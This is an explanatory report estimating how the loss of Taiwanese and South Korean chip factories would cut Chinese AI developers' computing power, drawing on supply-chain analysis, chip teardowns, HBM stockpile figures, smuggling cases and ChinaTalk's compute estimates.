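# How the loss of Taiwanese and South Korean chip factories would affect the computing power of Chinese AI developers

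## Where the chips used by Chinese AI developers are made

Large AI models run on accelerators, which are chip packages that do many calculations in parallel. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance rely on foreign accelerators, mostly from the American designer Nvidia, and Chinese ones, mostly from Huawei's Ascend series. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make the main parts of nearly every Nvidia accelerator, and until recently they also made the main parts of Huawei's best ones. If a war, a blockade or a Chinese takeover removed those factories from the market, Chinese developers would lose part of the computing power they own or rent to train models and serve users. No such loss has ever happened, so any figure for its size is an estimate that depends on assumptions about which factories stop, for how long, and what Chinese industry could make without them.

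### From wafer to server

An accelerator contains logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that hold the data and feed it to the logic dies. Advanced packaging joins the two on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with very dense wiring. The memory has to sit close to the logic dies because thousands of short wires carry far more data than a connection across a circuit board, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. A logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so newer accelerators contain two or more.

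Nvidia designs the H100, for example, which began shipping in 2022, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints it on silicon wafers using its 4-nanometre process, according to IFP, an American think tank. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American company Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They ship it to TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and TSMC combines the memory and logic in the final package. The standard H100 has six stacks of memory around one logic die, with five of the stacks enabled, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Other firms mount the finished package on a board, the board in a server and the server in a rack.

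Taiwanese companies also do much of that last work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* counts 150 Taiwanese supply-chain partners for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, and names Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec among the firms that AMD's rival system depends on. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its capacity is still in Taiwan. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced logic chips at 62 per cent. The concentration is even higher for AI accelerators, since nearly all of them except Huawei's pass through TSMC.

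The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Many of those dies reportedly came from TSMC, despite American export controls, and the memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix. The Ascend 950 of 2026 depends much more on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, and its two dies are only about 400 square millimetres each. According to Epoch AI, the dies are probably smaller to improve yield, because defects fall evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one, and SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's.

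| Step | Nvidia accelerator | Ascend 910C (2025) | Ascend 950 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, United States | Huawei, China | Huawei, China |
| Logic dies | TSMC, Taiwan | Many from TSMC, others from SMIC, China | Mainly SMIC |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, United States | Samsung and SK Hynix, from stockpiles and smuggling | CXMT and XMC, China; some smuggled foreign HBM |
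| Packaging | TSMC | Huawei's packaging partners | Huawei's packaging partners |
| Servers | Largely Taiwanese assemblers | Huawei | Huawei |

The memory entry for the Ascend 950 is the least certain in the table. One version of the chip, the 950PR, probably uses a cheaper, slower memory that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of working memory, already produces in quantity. The other, the 950DT, needs HBM. Epoch AI estimates from a model of factory capacity, not a count of shipments, that CXMT and the smaller firm XMC can supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of these chips in 2026. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, found in November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume and that Huawei did not name the source of its HBM. The same month, Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relayed a report that Huawei was telling some clients to find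 their own. If these later reports are right, the estimate is more likely too high than too low.

Packaging is less of a concern for Huawei. Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI considers packaging one of China's relative strengths. However, joining large dies to HBM at high yield is harder than most of the packaging these firms have done.

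### What an H100-equivalent measures

To add up accelerators of such different strength, most analysts use a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). They divide a chip's peak speed in FP8, an eight-bit number format, by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 950 reaches 1,000 trillion operations a second (1 PFLOPS), so it counts as about 0.5 H100e.

The older 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI compares the two chips in a 16-bit format. The totals in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, imply about 0.77 H100e per 910C. On paper, Huawei's newer chip is weaker than the 910C, in large part because of its smaller dies.

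The H100e unit leaves out memory, networking and software. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules, counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at serving users, because that work depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The two versions of the Ascend 950 share the same logic dies and so have the same H100e rating, but the 950DT reads memory at 4 terabytes a second and the 950PR at 1.6. A Chinese producer that lost access to HBM and switched to slower memory could therefore keep the same H100e total while its chips became less useful. Worldwide, Epoch AI's *AI chips* records growth of 4.6 times in a year in the capacity to run AI agents, against 2.6 times in plain 8-bit arithmetic.

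Whether many weak chips can replace a few strong ones depends partly on software and networking. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that they can, since AI is a parallel computing problem. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this. Huawei plans systems that link 8,192 Ascend chips, but data travelling between distant chips has to pass through shared links, so performance depends on how well the software keeps traffic local. Experience so far is mixed at best. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the training run still failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. An H100e made by Huawei is probably less useful in practice than one made by Nvidia, but nobody has measured the difference well.

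### Four ways to get computing power

Chinese developers get their computing power through four channels. One is legal imports, which are accelerators that foreign companies sell to China with their governments' permission. Nvidia sold its A100 there until the American controls of October 2022, then the slightly weakened A800 and H800 for a year, then the H20 until April 2025. Official sales then paused, and Epoch AI reported that over the following months Huawei became the largest source of computing power in China by rated speed. Imports have not ended, however. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 572,000, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*.

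Smuggled imports are accelerators that reach China in breach of export controls, usually the more powerful models that are banned from sale there. They made up perhaps a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia does not service them, so their owners bear the risk of breakdowns.

Domestic chips come from Huawei and from smaller designers such as Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. They are called domestic because they are designed in China, but they may be made elsewhere, as the 910C shows. In 2026, Chinese regulators were weighing a proposal to stop companies including Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries for their advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

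Offshore compute consists of accelerators outside mainland China that Chinese companies own or rent and use remotely. ByteDance, for example, uses a large cluster that the American company Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia. By ChinaTalk's count, offshore compute is the largest and least certain of the four channels. The US government has begun to act against it, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Sky News Arabia's *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI*.

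Legal imports, smuggled imports and offshore compute all consist mostly of Nvidia accelerators with TSMC logic and largely Korean memory, so counting them as three separate sources would overstate how well China has spread its risk. Only domestic chips have a partly separate supply chain. A foreign government could also cut off Chinese developers' access to offshore compute in a crisis, even if no factory stopped.

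### Stock and flow

The stock is the computing power already installed, and the flow is what a developer or a country adds in a year. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, already operates about 81,000 H100e of Ascend chips. TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in the same region, which at 0.5 H100e each would also come to about 81,000. Horinger is part of the stock and would keep running after the loss of a foreign chip factory, but DeepSeek's site depends on the flow, because Huawei has yet to make the accelerators for it.

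Losing the factories would therefore first reduce the supply of new accelerators. Installed accelerators wear out slowly, and developers use them for years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading accelerator and the last frontier model trained on it. Epoch AI also assumes that it takes about five months to go from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend, so parts already in production would still arrive after the loss. Chinese firms also have a stockpile of foreign logic dies and HBM that they have not yet built into accelerators, but it is shrinking. Epoch AI models Huawei's share as fully used by the end of 2026.

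Losing the supply of new chips would still matter, because the world's stock of AI computing power is growing so quickly. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. As an illustration, if a developer's stock grew at that pace, 100 units today would become 250 in a year and 625 in two. If the supply stopped completely and no chips wore out, the developer would still have 100 units, which is 40 per cent of the planned stock after one year and 16 per cent after two. Chinese developers would still have whatever chips domestic factories kept making, so the real shortfall should be smaller.

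### Blockade, destruction, seizure and embargo

In a blockade, the factories are intact but cannot ship chips. Shipments can resume when the blockade ends, although a long one would also keep out the materials and spare parts that the factories need. If the factories are destroyed, supply returns only when someone rebuilds them or adds capacity elsewhere. Seizure by China is the only case in which Chinese developers could end up with more chips than before.

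China is unlikely to gain working chip factories by invading Taiwan. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that fighting would probably destroy much of Taiwan's manufacturing, and that China would struggle to win the cooperation of TSMC's engineers, who hold a good part of the company's know-how. If so, the main effect of a war would be that everyone loses Taiwanese production. The argument is untested reasoning about incentives, but the supply chain gives it some support. TSMC's most advanced production uses extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. A captured factory would need ASML's parts and service to keep running.

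An equipment embargo is a halt to foreign sales of chipmaking machines, parts, materials and service to China. It would go well beyond the present controls, which bar the most advanced machines but allow many others. It could accompany any of the three cases, and it is a separate variable because governments choose it, whereas the loss of a factory is a physical event. A blockade might end in a settlement before anyone imposed an embargo. After a seizure, an embargo would be the obvious way to keep China from using the factories it had taken.

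The embargo would affect the one source of chips that would remain after the loss of Taiwan. According to the same forum essay, it would be hard to cut off Chinese chip production without bombing the factories, but this may underestimate how much the factories depend on foreign suppliers. Three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, each made more than 30 per cent of its sales in China in fiscal 2025, according to KrASIA. Any estimate of the effect on computing power depends partly on an assumption about how long SMIC and CXMT could run without such suppliers.

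### Why losing Taiwan differs from losing South Korea

Taiwan matters mainly for logic dies and packaging, and South Korea mainly for memory. If Taiwan's factories stopped and South Korea's did not, production of new Nvidia accelerators would nearly stop, and so would legal imports, smuggled imports and any growth in offshore compute. Huawei could go on making Ascends from SMIC's dies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM by value in 2025, and without TSMC most of that memory would have no accelerator to go into. American rules bar its sale to Chinese customers, but a glut might make smuggling cheaper and easier to hide.

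If South Korea's factories stopped and Taiwan's did not, TSMC could still make logic dies in full volume, but Micron would be the only one of the three big HBM makers left to supply memory for them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reported that HBM was already sold out in 2026. The output of Nvidia accelerators would therefore fall steeply, and Chinese buyers would compete for what remained. Huawei would also be hurt, since the foreign HBM that still reaches it comes largely from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both companies run large memory plants in China that a war in Korea would not damage, but Epoch AI's model of Chinese HBM supply includes only CXMT and XMC. Until those two make HBM in volume, Huawei would have to rely on chips like the 950PR, which has slower memory and a narrower range of uses.

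## Teardowns, trade records and enforcement cases on the origin of China's chips

Huawei says little about who makes the parts of its Ascend accelerators, so outsiders have taken the chips apart or traced wafers, memory and servers through company accounts, customs records and court cases. Teardowns provide the strongest evidence because they rest on physical measurement, but they cover only the units that someone managed to buy, and those units are months or years old by the time the results appear.

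### How a teardown identifies a chip's maker

Until late 2024, most observers assumed that SMIC made the Ascend 910B, the single-die chip that came before the 910C. TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 from 2019 until September 2020, when American restrictions ended its work for Huawei. Tom's Hardware had also reported that the 910B's die was considerably larger than the original's, which would be consistent with a less dense Chinese process.

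TechInsights, a Canadian company that sells chip analyses, bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and ground down its processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. It concluded that TSMC had made the die. Taipei Times (2024) dates the finding to 9 October 2024. The report was not public, and Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) relied on people familiar with the teardown.

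Teardowns can identify the factory that made a chip because Huawei designs the circuit but the factory determines its finest physical details. Each manufacturing process has its own minimum widths and spacings, memory cells and stack of metal wiring layers. Analysts remove the layers one at a time, measure these features and compare them with chips whose maker they know. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* covers the process, wiring stack and memory cells of the original 910, and attributes the chip to TSMC's N7+ process.

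Teardowns can also show that a chip was made in China. TechInsights attributed the Kirin 9000S, a Huawei phone processor, to SMIC, and has since confirmed that the Kirin 9030 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process. Its finding on the 910B is more convincing because the company had already identified SMIC's work in Huawei chips.

However, the dimensions of a die do not show when the factory made it. heise online thought that Huawei might be using old stock from before the ban for the 910B, that TSMC might still be making chips for it through another company, or that SMIC might have copied TSMC's process more closely than anyone thought. Old stock was a serious possibility because TechInsights had found a TSMC processor in Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop that some people took for SMIC's work. The package dated from the 35th week of 2020, two weeks before the ban, according to 3DTested. Old stock was a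 poorer explanation for the 910B, because its die was a different design from the one TSMC had made for Huawei until 2020.

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had obtained Huawei's 910C and finished its initial analyses. In October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights said it had found TSMC dies and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix in multiple samples. The HBM was an older generation.

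Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, published by the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs and that every one contained TSMC dies. This is good evidence that TSMC supplied a large share of the dies, but it does not rule out that SMIC made some of them. The buyers did not draw a random sample, and units sold early are more likely to contain stockpiled TSMC dies. SemiAnalysis later counted dies from both companies in Huawei's 2025 shipments.

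### The Sophgo orders

The most likely route for the TSMC dies was through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, citing Reuters, reports that Sophgo had ordered a chip from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and said on 23 October 2024 that it had notified the Taiwanese and US governments. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, Sophgo replied that it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei.

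Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both treat it as settled that Huawei bought the wafers through Sophgo, and both value them at about $500 million. The teardowns support their account of who made the dies but cannot show who passed them to Huawei, so Sophgo's role remains an allegation, which the company denies.

American export-control officials reportedly met TSMC in mid-October 2024 to discuss its supply chains. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC was being fined $1 billion, but they cited no order or settlement, so the fine is best treated as unconfirmed. By September 2025 the authorities had introduced some checks on foundries' customers, but SemiAnalysis considered the checks too weak.

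The number of dies Huawei received matters more for Chinese computing power than the legal outcome. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that it received more than 2.9 million, which could be used in either the 910B or the 910C. An earlier article by their colleagues gives the same figure, enough for 800,000 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million 910Cs with two.

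A rough calculation suggests that $500 million could have bought 2.9 million dies. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres. Assuming TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers. Each wafer would have had to yield 58 good dies, or a little over 70 per cent, which is believable for a process TSMC had run for years.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reached a lower figure. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, CSIS's sources said that TSMC had made over 2 million dies for Huawei, enough for 1 million 910Cs. They also said that about 75 per cent of 910Cs got through advanced packaging, which would leave about 750,000 finished chips.

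The difference between the two counts affects how many dies Huawei needed from SMIC. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain just under 2 million dies if each 910C has two and every other chip has one. If a quarter of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million. A stockpile of 2.9 million would have covered that without any dies from SMIC, while a stockpile of 2 million would have left SMIC to supply roughly 600,000.

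In either case, Huawei's shipments in those two years are poor evidence of what Chinese factories could make alone. The rise in the total from 507,000 to 805,000 reflects, at least in large part, how fast Huawei was using up Taiwanese dies rather than growth in SMIC's production.

### The memory bought before the December 2024 controls

Chinese firms bought most of Huawei's stock of HBM openly and legally, before American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* pointed out that the plan for those controls had leaked in August, so buyers had months to prepare.

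SemiAnalysis estimates the total at 13 million stacks, a figure that is not a customs total. Samsung sold 11.4 million of them directly to China, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. Other suppliers and routes account for the rest. Epoch AI also uses 13 million, but SemiAnalysis had published the same number in April 2025, so Epoch AI's figure is not independent confirmation.

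A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips before packaging losses. The TSMC dies would have been enough for 1.45 million by SemiAnalysis's count. The Taiwanese and Korean stockpiles were therefore each enough for about the same number of 910Cs.

TechInsights found an older generation of HBM in the 910C chips it opened, and most of the Samsung memory in the stockpile was HBM2E, according to Epoch AI. This match is some evidence that the 910C's memory came from the stockpile and not from newer, smuggled parts.

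Epoch AI also worked out how much of the memory Huawei still had at the start of 2026:

- It assumed that 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, which gives 10.4 million.
- It estimated that Huawei had since built about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight.
- It assumed that 80 per cent of the packages worked, so those chips used up about 7.6 million stacks.
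- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make about 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same packaging losses.

The last figure is much less certain than the total, because it is the difference between two large estimates. If Huawei had received 90 per cent of the stacks instead of 80, the remainder would be enough for about 410,000 chips, nearly 50 per cent more. Nobody outside Huawei and its suppliers knows the true share.

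### Smuggled memory and distributors' revenue

Some HBM probably kept reaching China after the controls took effect. The evidence comes largely from the published financial accounts of two companies that handle Samsung memory. Patel and colleagues alleged in April 2025 that HBM was entering China inside finished packages, which the controls still allowed, and that Chinese buyers were then extracting it. They cited a sharp rise in one distributor's revenue since the start of the year.

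Epoch AI used both companies' revenue to estimate how much HBM was smuggled. It took their normal monthly revenue as a baseline, treated everything above it as sales of smuggled HBM and divided by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It then assumed that 80 per cent went to Huawei. By this estimate, the memory smuggled in 2025 was enough for about 150,000 910Cs, and the memory smuggled in 2026 would be enough for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs.

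Producing 150,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes of memory each would imply about $450 million of excess revenue in 2025, if packaging losses were again 20 per cent. If smugglers charged $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would mean half as much memory.

Memory prices have also been climbing, which would raise a distributor's revenue even if it sold no more stacks than before. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative and recommends treating it as a scenario. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis believed this route had closed, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal, though it thought other routes might exist. There is fair reason to think some HBM was smuggled, but the amount could easily be several times smaller or larger than Epoch AI's figure.

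### Customs records and seized servers

Foreign parts also enter China inside smuggled Nvidia accelerators, and customs data give some idea of the scale. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

A gap of this kind would appear if servers left Malaysia under a false description. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). But two countries' records can also disagree for harmless reasons, because the countries may value the same goods differently or one may leave out goods that only pass through a free-trade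 zone. Epoch AI therefore describes the data as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but does not claim proof.

Epoch AI equates the $2.5 billion of servers in the largest American case with about 141,000 H100e. At the same ratio, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e, or roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of all computing power smuggled by the end of 2025. The figure could be as low as 90,000 if the importers declared black-market prices, which Epoch AI puts at up to twice the manufacturer's price.

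Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia are harder to interpret. They rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also attracting new data centres, and the category includes other kinds of computers. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched government records for shipments of restricted chips over six months. It counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned and considered its total almost certainly too low.

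Individual cases are more specific, though many are still allegations. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes a November 2026 investigation by The Information, a technology news outlet, and an American indictment from October. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) covers a rack of servers found in Shanghai.

| Case | Quantity | Status | Source |
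|---|---|---|---|
| Servers from an American maker, 2024–25 | $2.5 billion sold to an intermediary; $510 million explicitly said to have reached China | Criminal charges | Epoch AI |
| Singaporean cloud company, to late 2025 | About 50,000 accelerators imported but missing from its data centres | Inference from press reports | Epoch AI |
| Network in China and Singapore | About 240,000 Nvidia accelerators, worth at least $7.5 billion | Press allegation that Reuters could not verify | Outlook India |
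| American computer supplier, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Criminal charges | Outlook India |
| Kuala Lumpur airport, 2026 | 72 servers in June, 30 in October | Seized; destination not disclosed | Associated Press |
| Rack in a Shanghai data centre, 2026 | 72 Nvidia accelerators | Maker traced the serial numbers | The Rakyat Post |

The Shanghai rack is the strongest single piece of evidence, though a small one. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built it, matched the rack's serial numbers to a unit it had legally delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The rack contains Nvidia Blackwell accelerators, so Taiwanese chips were still reaching China long after TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo.

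The alleged network of 240,000 accelerators is the largest case and would change the totals most. The Information linked it to the same Singaporean cloud company as the 50,000 missing accelerators. The two reports may be about different chips, because Epoch AI thinks the 50,000 are mostly Blackwells, while the 240,000 are mainly the older H100 and H200. Some of the 240,000 are weaker A100s, so together they would come to somewhat less than 240,000 H100e. That could still be about a third of everything Epoch AI thought had been smuggled by the end of 2025. If so, either most smuggling ran through a few large operations or Epoch AI's median estimate is too low.

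### The Ascend 950 and other recent chips

All this evidence is weaker for the chips Huawei is making now. For the Ascend 950, Epoch AI relies partly on a purported photograph of the 950PR. It shows two compute dies in the centre, with modules above and below that look like memory but sit too far from the dies to be HBM. The photograph is reasonable evidence about the type of memory, but it cannot show who made the dies. That would take measurements like those TechInsights made on the 910B and 910C.

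The claim that SMIC makes the 950's dies is therefore an inference, though a good one. Huawei lost its known route to TSMC in 2024, and TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* reports finding SMIC's N+3 process in the Kirin 9030. Epoch AI says the 950 uses the same process. But a phone processor is much easier to make than an accelerator. Epoch AI illustrates this with an earlier Kirin die of 137 square millimetres, and assumes that 70 per cent of these dies work. At the same defect rate, about 35 per cent of dies the size of the 950's would work, and about 18 per cent of dies the size of the 910C's. The Kirin finding shows that SMIC can run the process, but not how many good Ascend dies SMIC gets from it.

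The evidence on the smaller designers is indirect. Patel and colleagues describe Cambricon as an SMIC customer that would get more supply as Huawei moved to its own factories. Chinese regulators considered barring Alibaba from using foreign foundries, so it probably still uses them for some of its chips. If so, a war over Taiwan would reduce the supply of some Chinese-designed chips as well as Nvidia's.

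AI servers also need chips other than accelerators. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that it believed TSMC was making the switch chips that connect Huawei's Ascends to one another, through shell companies, and also Huawei's data-centre processor. It published no teardown of the switch chips, so this claim should be treated with more caution than the one about the 910C. If it was right and the arrangement continues, SMIC would have to make these chips too if Taiwan's factories were lost, using wafers that Huawei could otherwise have used for Ascends.

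## Counts of the computing power China already has

No government or company publishes a full count of the accelerators that Chinese firms own or rent. In 2026, two analysts at ChinaTalk each estimated the total without seeing the other's numbers. One added up the chips that had reached Chinese users, and the other worked out how many chips China's AI services and training runs would need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Chinese developers would have to rely on this stock if the supply of new accelerators stopped.

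### Counting the chips

The supply-side count covers the chips that Chinese users had acquired or could rent by about the end of 2025. ChinaTalk gives a median and a 90 per cent range for each of the four channels.

| Channel | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
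| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Offshore compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The count of legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their revenue. The largest part is about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which together have the computing power of only 224,000 H100s. H800s add the equivalent of another 116,000 H100s.

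Huawei accounts for 78 per cent of the domestic total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Nine smaller designers make up the rest. One of them, Alibaba's T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, which together equal only 70,500 H100e. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips deliver their advertised speed, so their real contribution could be smaller.

The smuggling figure combines two estimates, and the one for 2024 is probably too high. ChinaTalk took the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, and counted each chip as one H100e. But CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were weaker A100s. The CNAS median was about 103,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI.

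ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 is 312,000 H100e. This is the median of a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for each uncertain input many times and records the spread of results. The same simulation gave 240,000 before American prosecutors charged people linked to the server maker Supermicro, so one criminal case raised the estimate by 30 per cent.

ChinaTalk also simulated offshore compute. It assigned ranges to known projects, such as ByteDance's cluster in Johor and sites that Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered access. There is little evidence on how large that multiplier should be.

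The overall range is probably too wide. Its published limits almost exactly match the sums of the low ends (1.75 million) and high ends (4.8 million) of the four estimates. The total would reach those limits only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, a rough calculation gives a range of about 2.2 to 4 million.

However, the count does not deduct chips that have burnt out, and it excludes gaming and workstation cards. Chinese companies bought more than a million of those cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which cites the Financial Times. They are mostly useful for simpler work, but China could still fall back on them.

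### Estimating from the work the chips do

ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate begins with inference, which means running finished models for users. The calculation has five steps:

1. Serving all of China's AI users takes about 237,000 H100e running day and night.
2. Inference chips are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, since demand drops overnight and operators keep some capacity free for busy periods. Dividing 237,000 by 0.55 gives 431,000 H100e.
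3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster is assumed to run for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation, or 2,336 hours, so this work needs about 128,000 H100e.
4. Together, inference and training need an installed base of about 558,000 H100e.
5. Only about 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

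Several inputs are guesses. The largest part of the inference figure is 50,000 H100e for business customers. ChinaTalk based it on OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, those customers would need about 41,000 H100e running constantly. ChinaTalk then guessed at the rest of the American market and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40 per cent as much as American ones.

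ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million casual users, each using 1,000 tokens a day, need only about 1,000 H100e. The same traffic would need nearly 16,000 at the rate it used for business customers, so it presumably assumed much smaller models for casual use. It adds another 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems, the figure the analyst was least confident in.

The training estimate starts from a firmer figure, DeepSeek's disclosure that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. ChinaTalk multiplied this by 1.5 because it believed Chinese labs have reasons to understate their computing power. It then assumed several runs a year at five large developers and less training at fifteen smaller ones.

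The last step, in which ChinaTalk divides 558,000 H100e by 20 per cent, affects the answer most and is the hardest to defend. The 20 per cent allows for all idle time, from chips still in transit to training hardware waiting between runs. But the 558,000 H100e already includes inference chips that are idle overnight and training clusters that are idle for eight months of the year, so the calculation counts much of the same idle time twice.

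A consistent estimate would divide only the chips in use by the share in use. Inference uses 237,000 H100e, and training uses about 34,000, averaged over the whole year. Dividing the sum by 20 per cent gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published total. ChinaTalk's range of 10 to 30 per cent for the share in use would give 0.9 to 2.7 million.

The 20 per cent could instead mean the share of purchased chips that are installed and in service. The arithmetic would then be correct, but four out of five of them would be in transit, in storage or in unfinished data centres. Epoch AI assumes that in 2025 CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, put its chips into service five weeks to three months after buying them. Chinese firms may be slower, but probably not by enough to leave most of their chips unused.

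High chip prices in China are another reason to doubt that so much capacity is idle. Tom's Hardware reported that a rack of Nvidia B300s, which sells for about $600,000 elsewhere, sold for $2.8 million in China in autumn 2026. Companies with plenty of good chips to spare would not pay that. But some of the idle chips may be weak or belong to owners who do not rent them out, so a surplus and a shortage could exist together.

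### How much the agreement proves

The match between the two ChinaTalk totals is weak evidence that 2.8 million H100e is right, even though the analysts worked separately. The demand-side method gives 1.9 million if 30 per cent of chips are in use and 5.6 million if 10 per cent are, and almost any plausible supply count would have fallen within that range. Near the central value, changing the assumed share of chips in use by one percentage point shifts the estimate by about 140,000 H100e.

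The two totals also differ because the demand-side method estimates chips that China has purchased, whereas the supply-side count includes about a million H100e that Chinese firms rent. Without the rented chips, the supply-side count falls to 1.8 million, which is within the corrected demand-side range of 0.9 to 2.7 million. The two methods therefore support a stock of one or two million H100e in China, but they cannot narrow the estimate much further.

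Such a comparison is more informative when its main inputs come from company disclosures and reported spending, as they do for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 in two ways. OpenAI disclosed about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which implies 1.74 million H100e given the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, implies a similar 1.64 million. No Chinese developer has disclosed comparable figures.

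There may be an official Chinese figure. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's supply-side article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which reportedly put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. The comment does not give the number format. The total would be about 800,000 H100e if measured in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 1.6 million in 16-bit arithmetic, where an H100 runs half as fast. The 16-bit figure would be close to ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, but the official figure needs checking.

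### Why other totals differ

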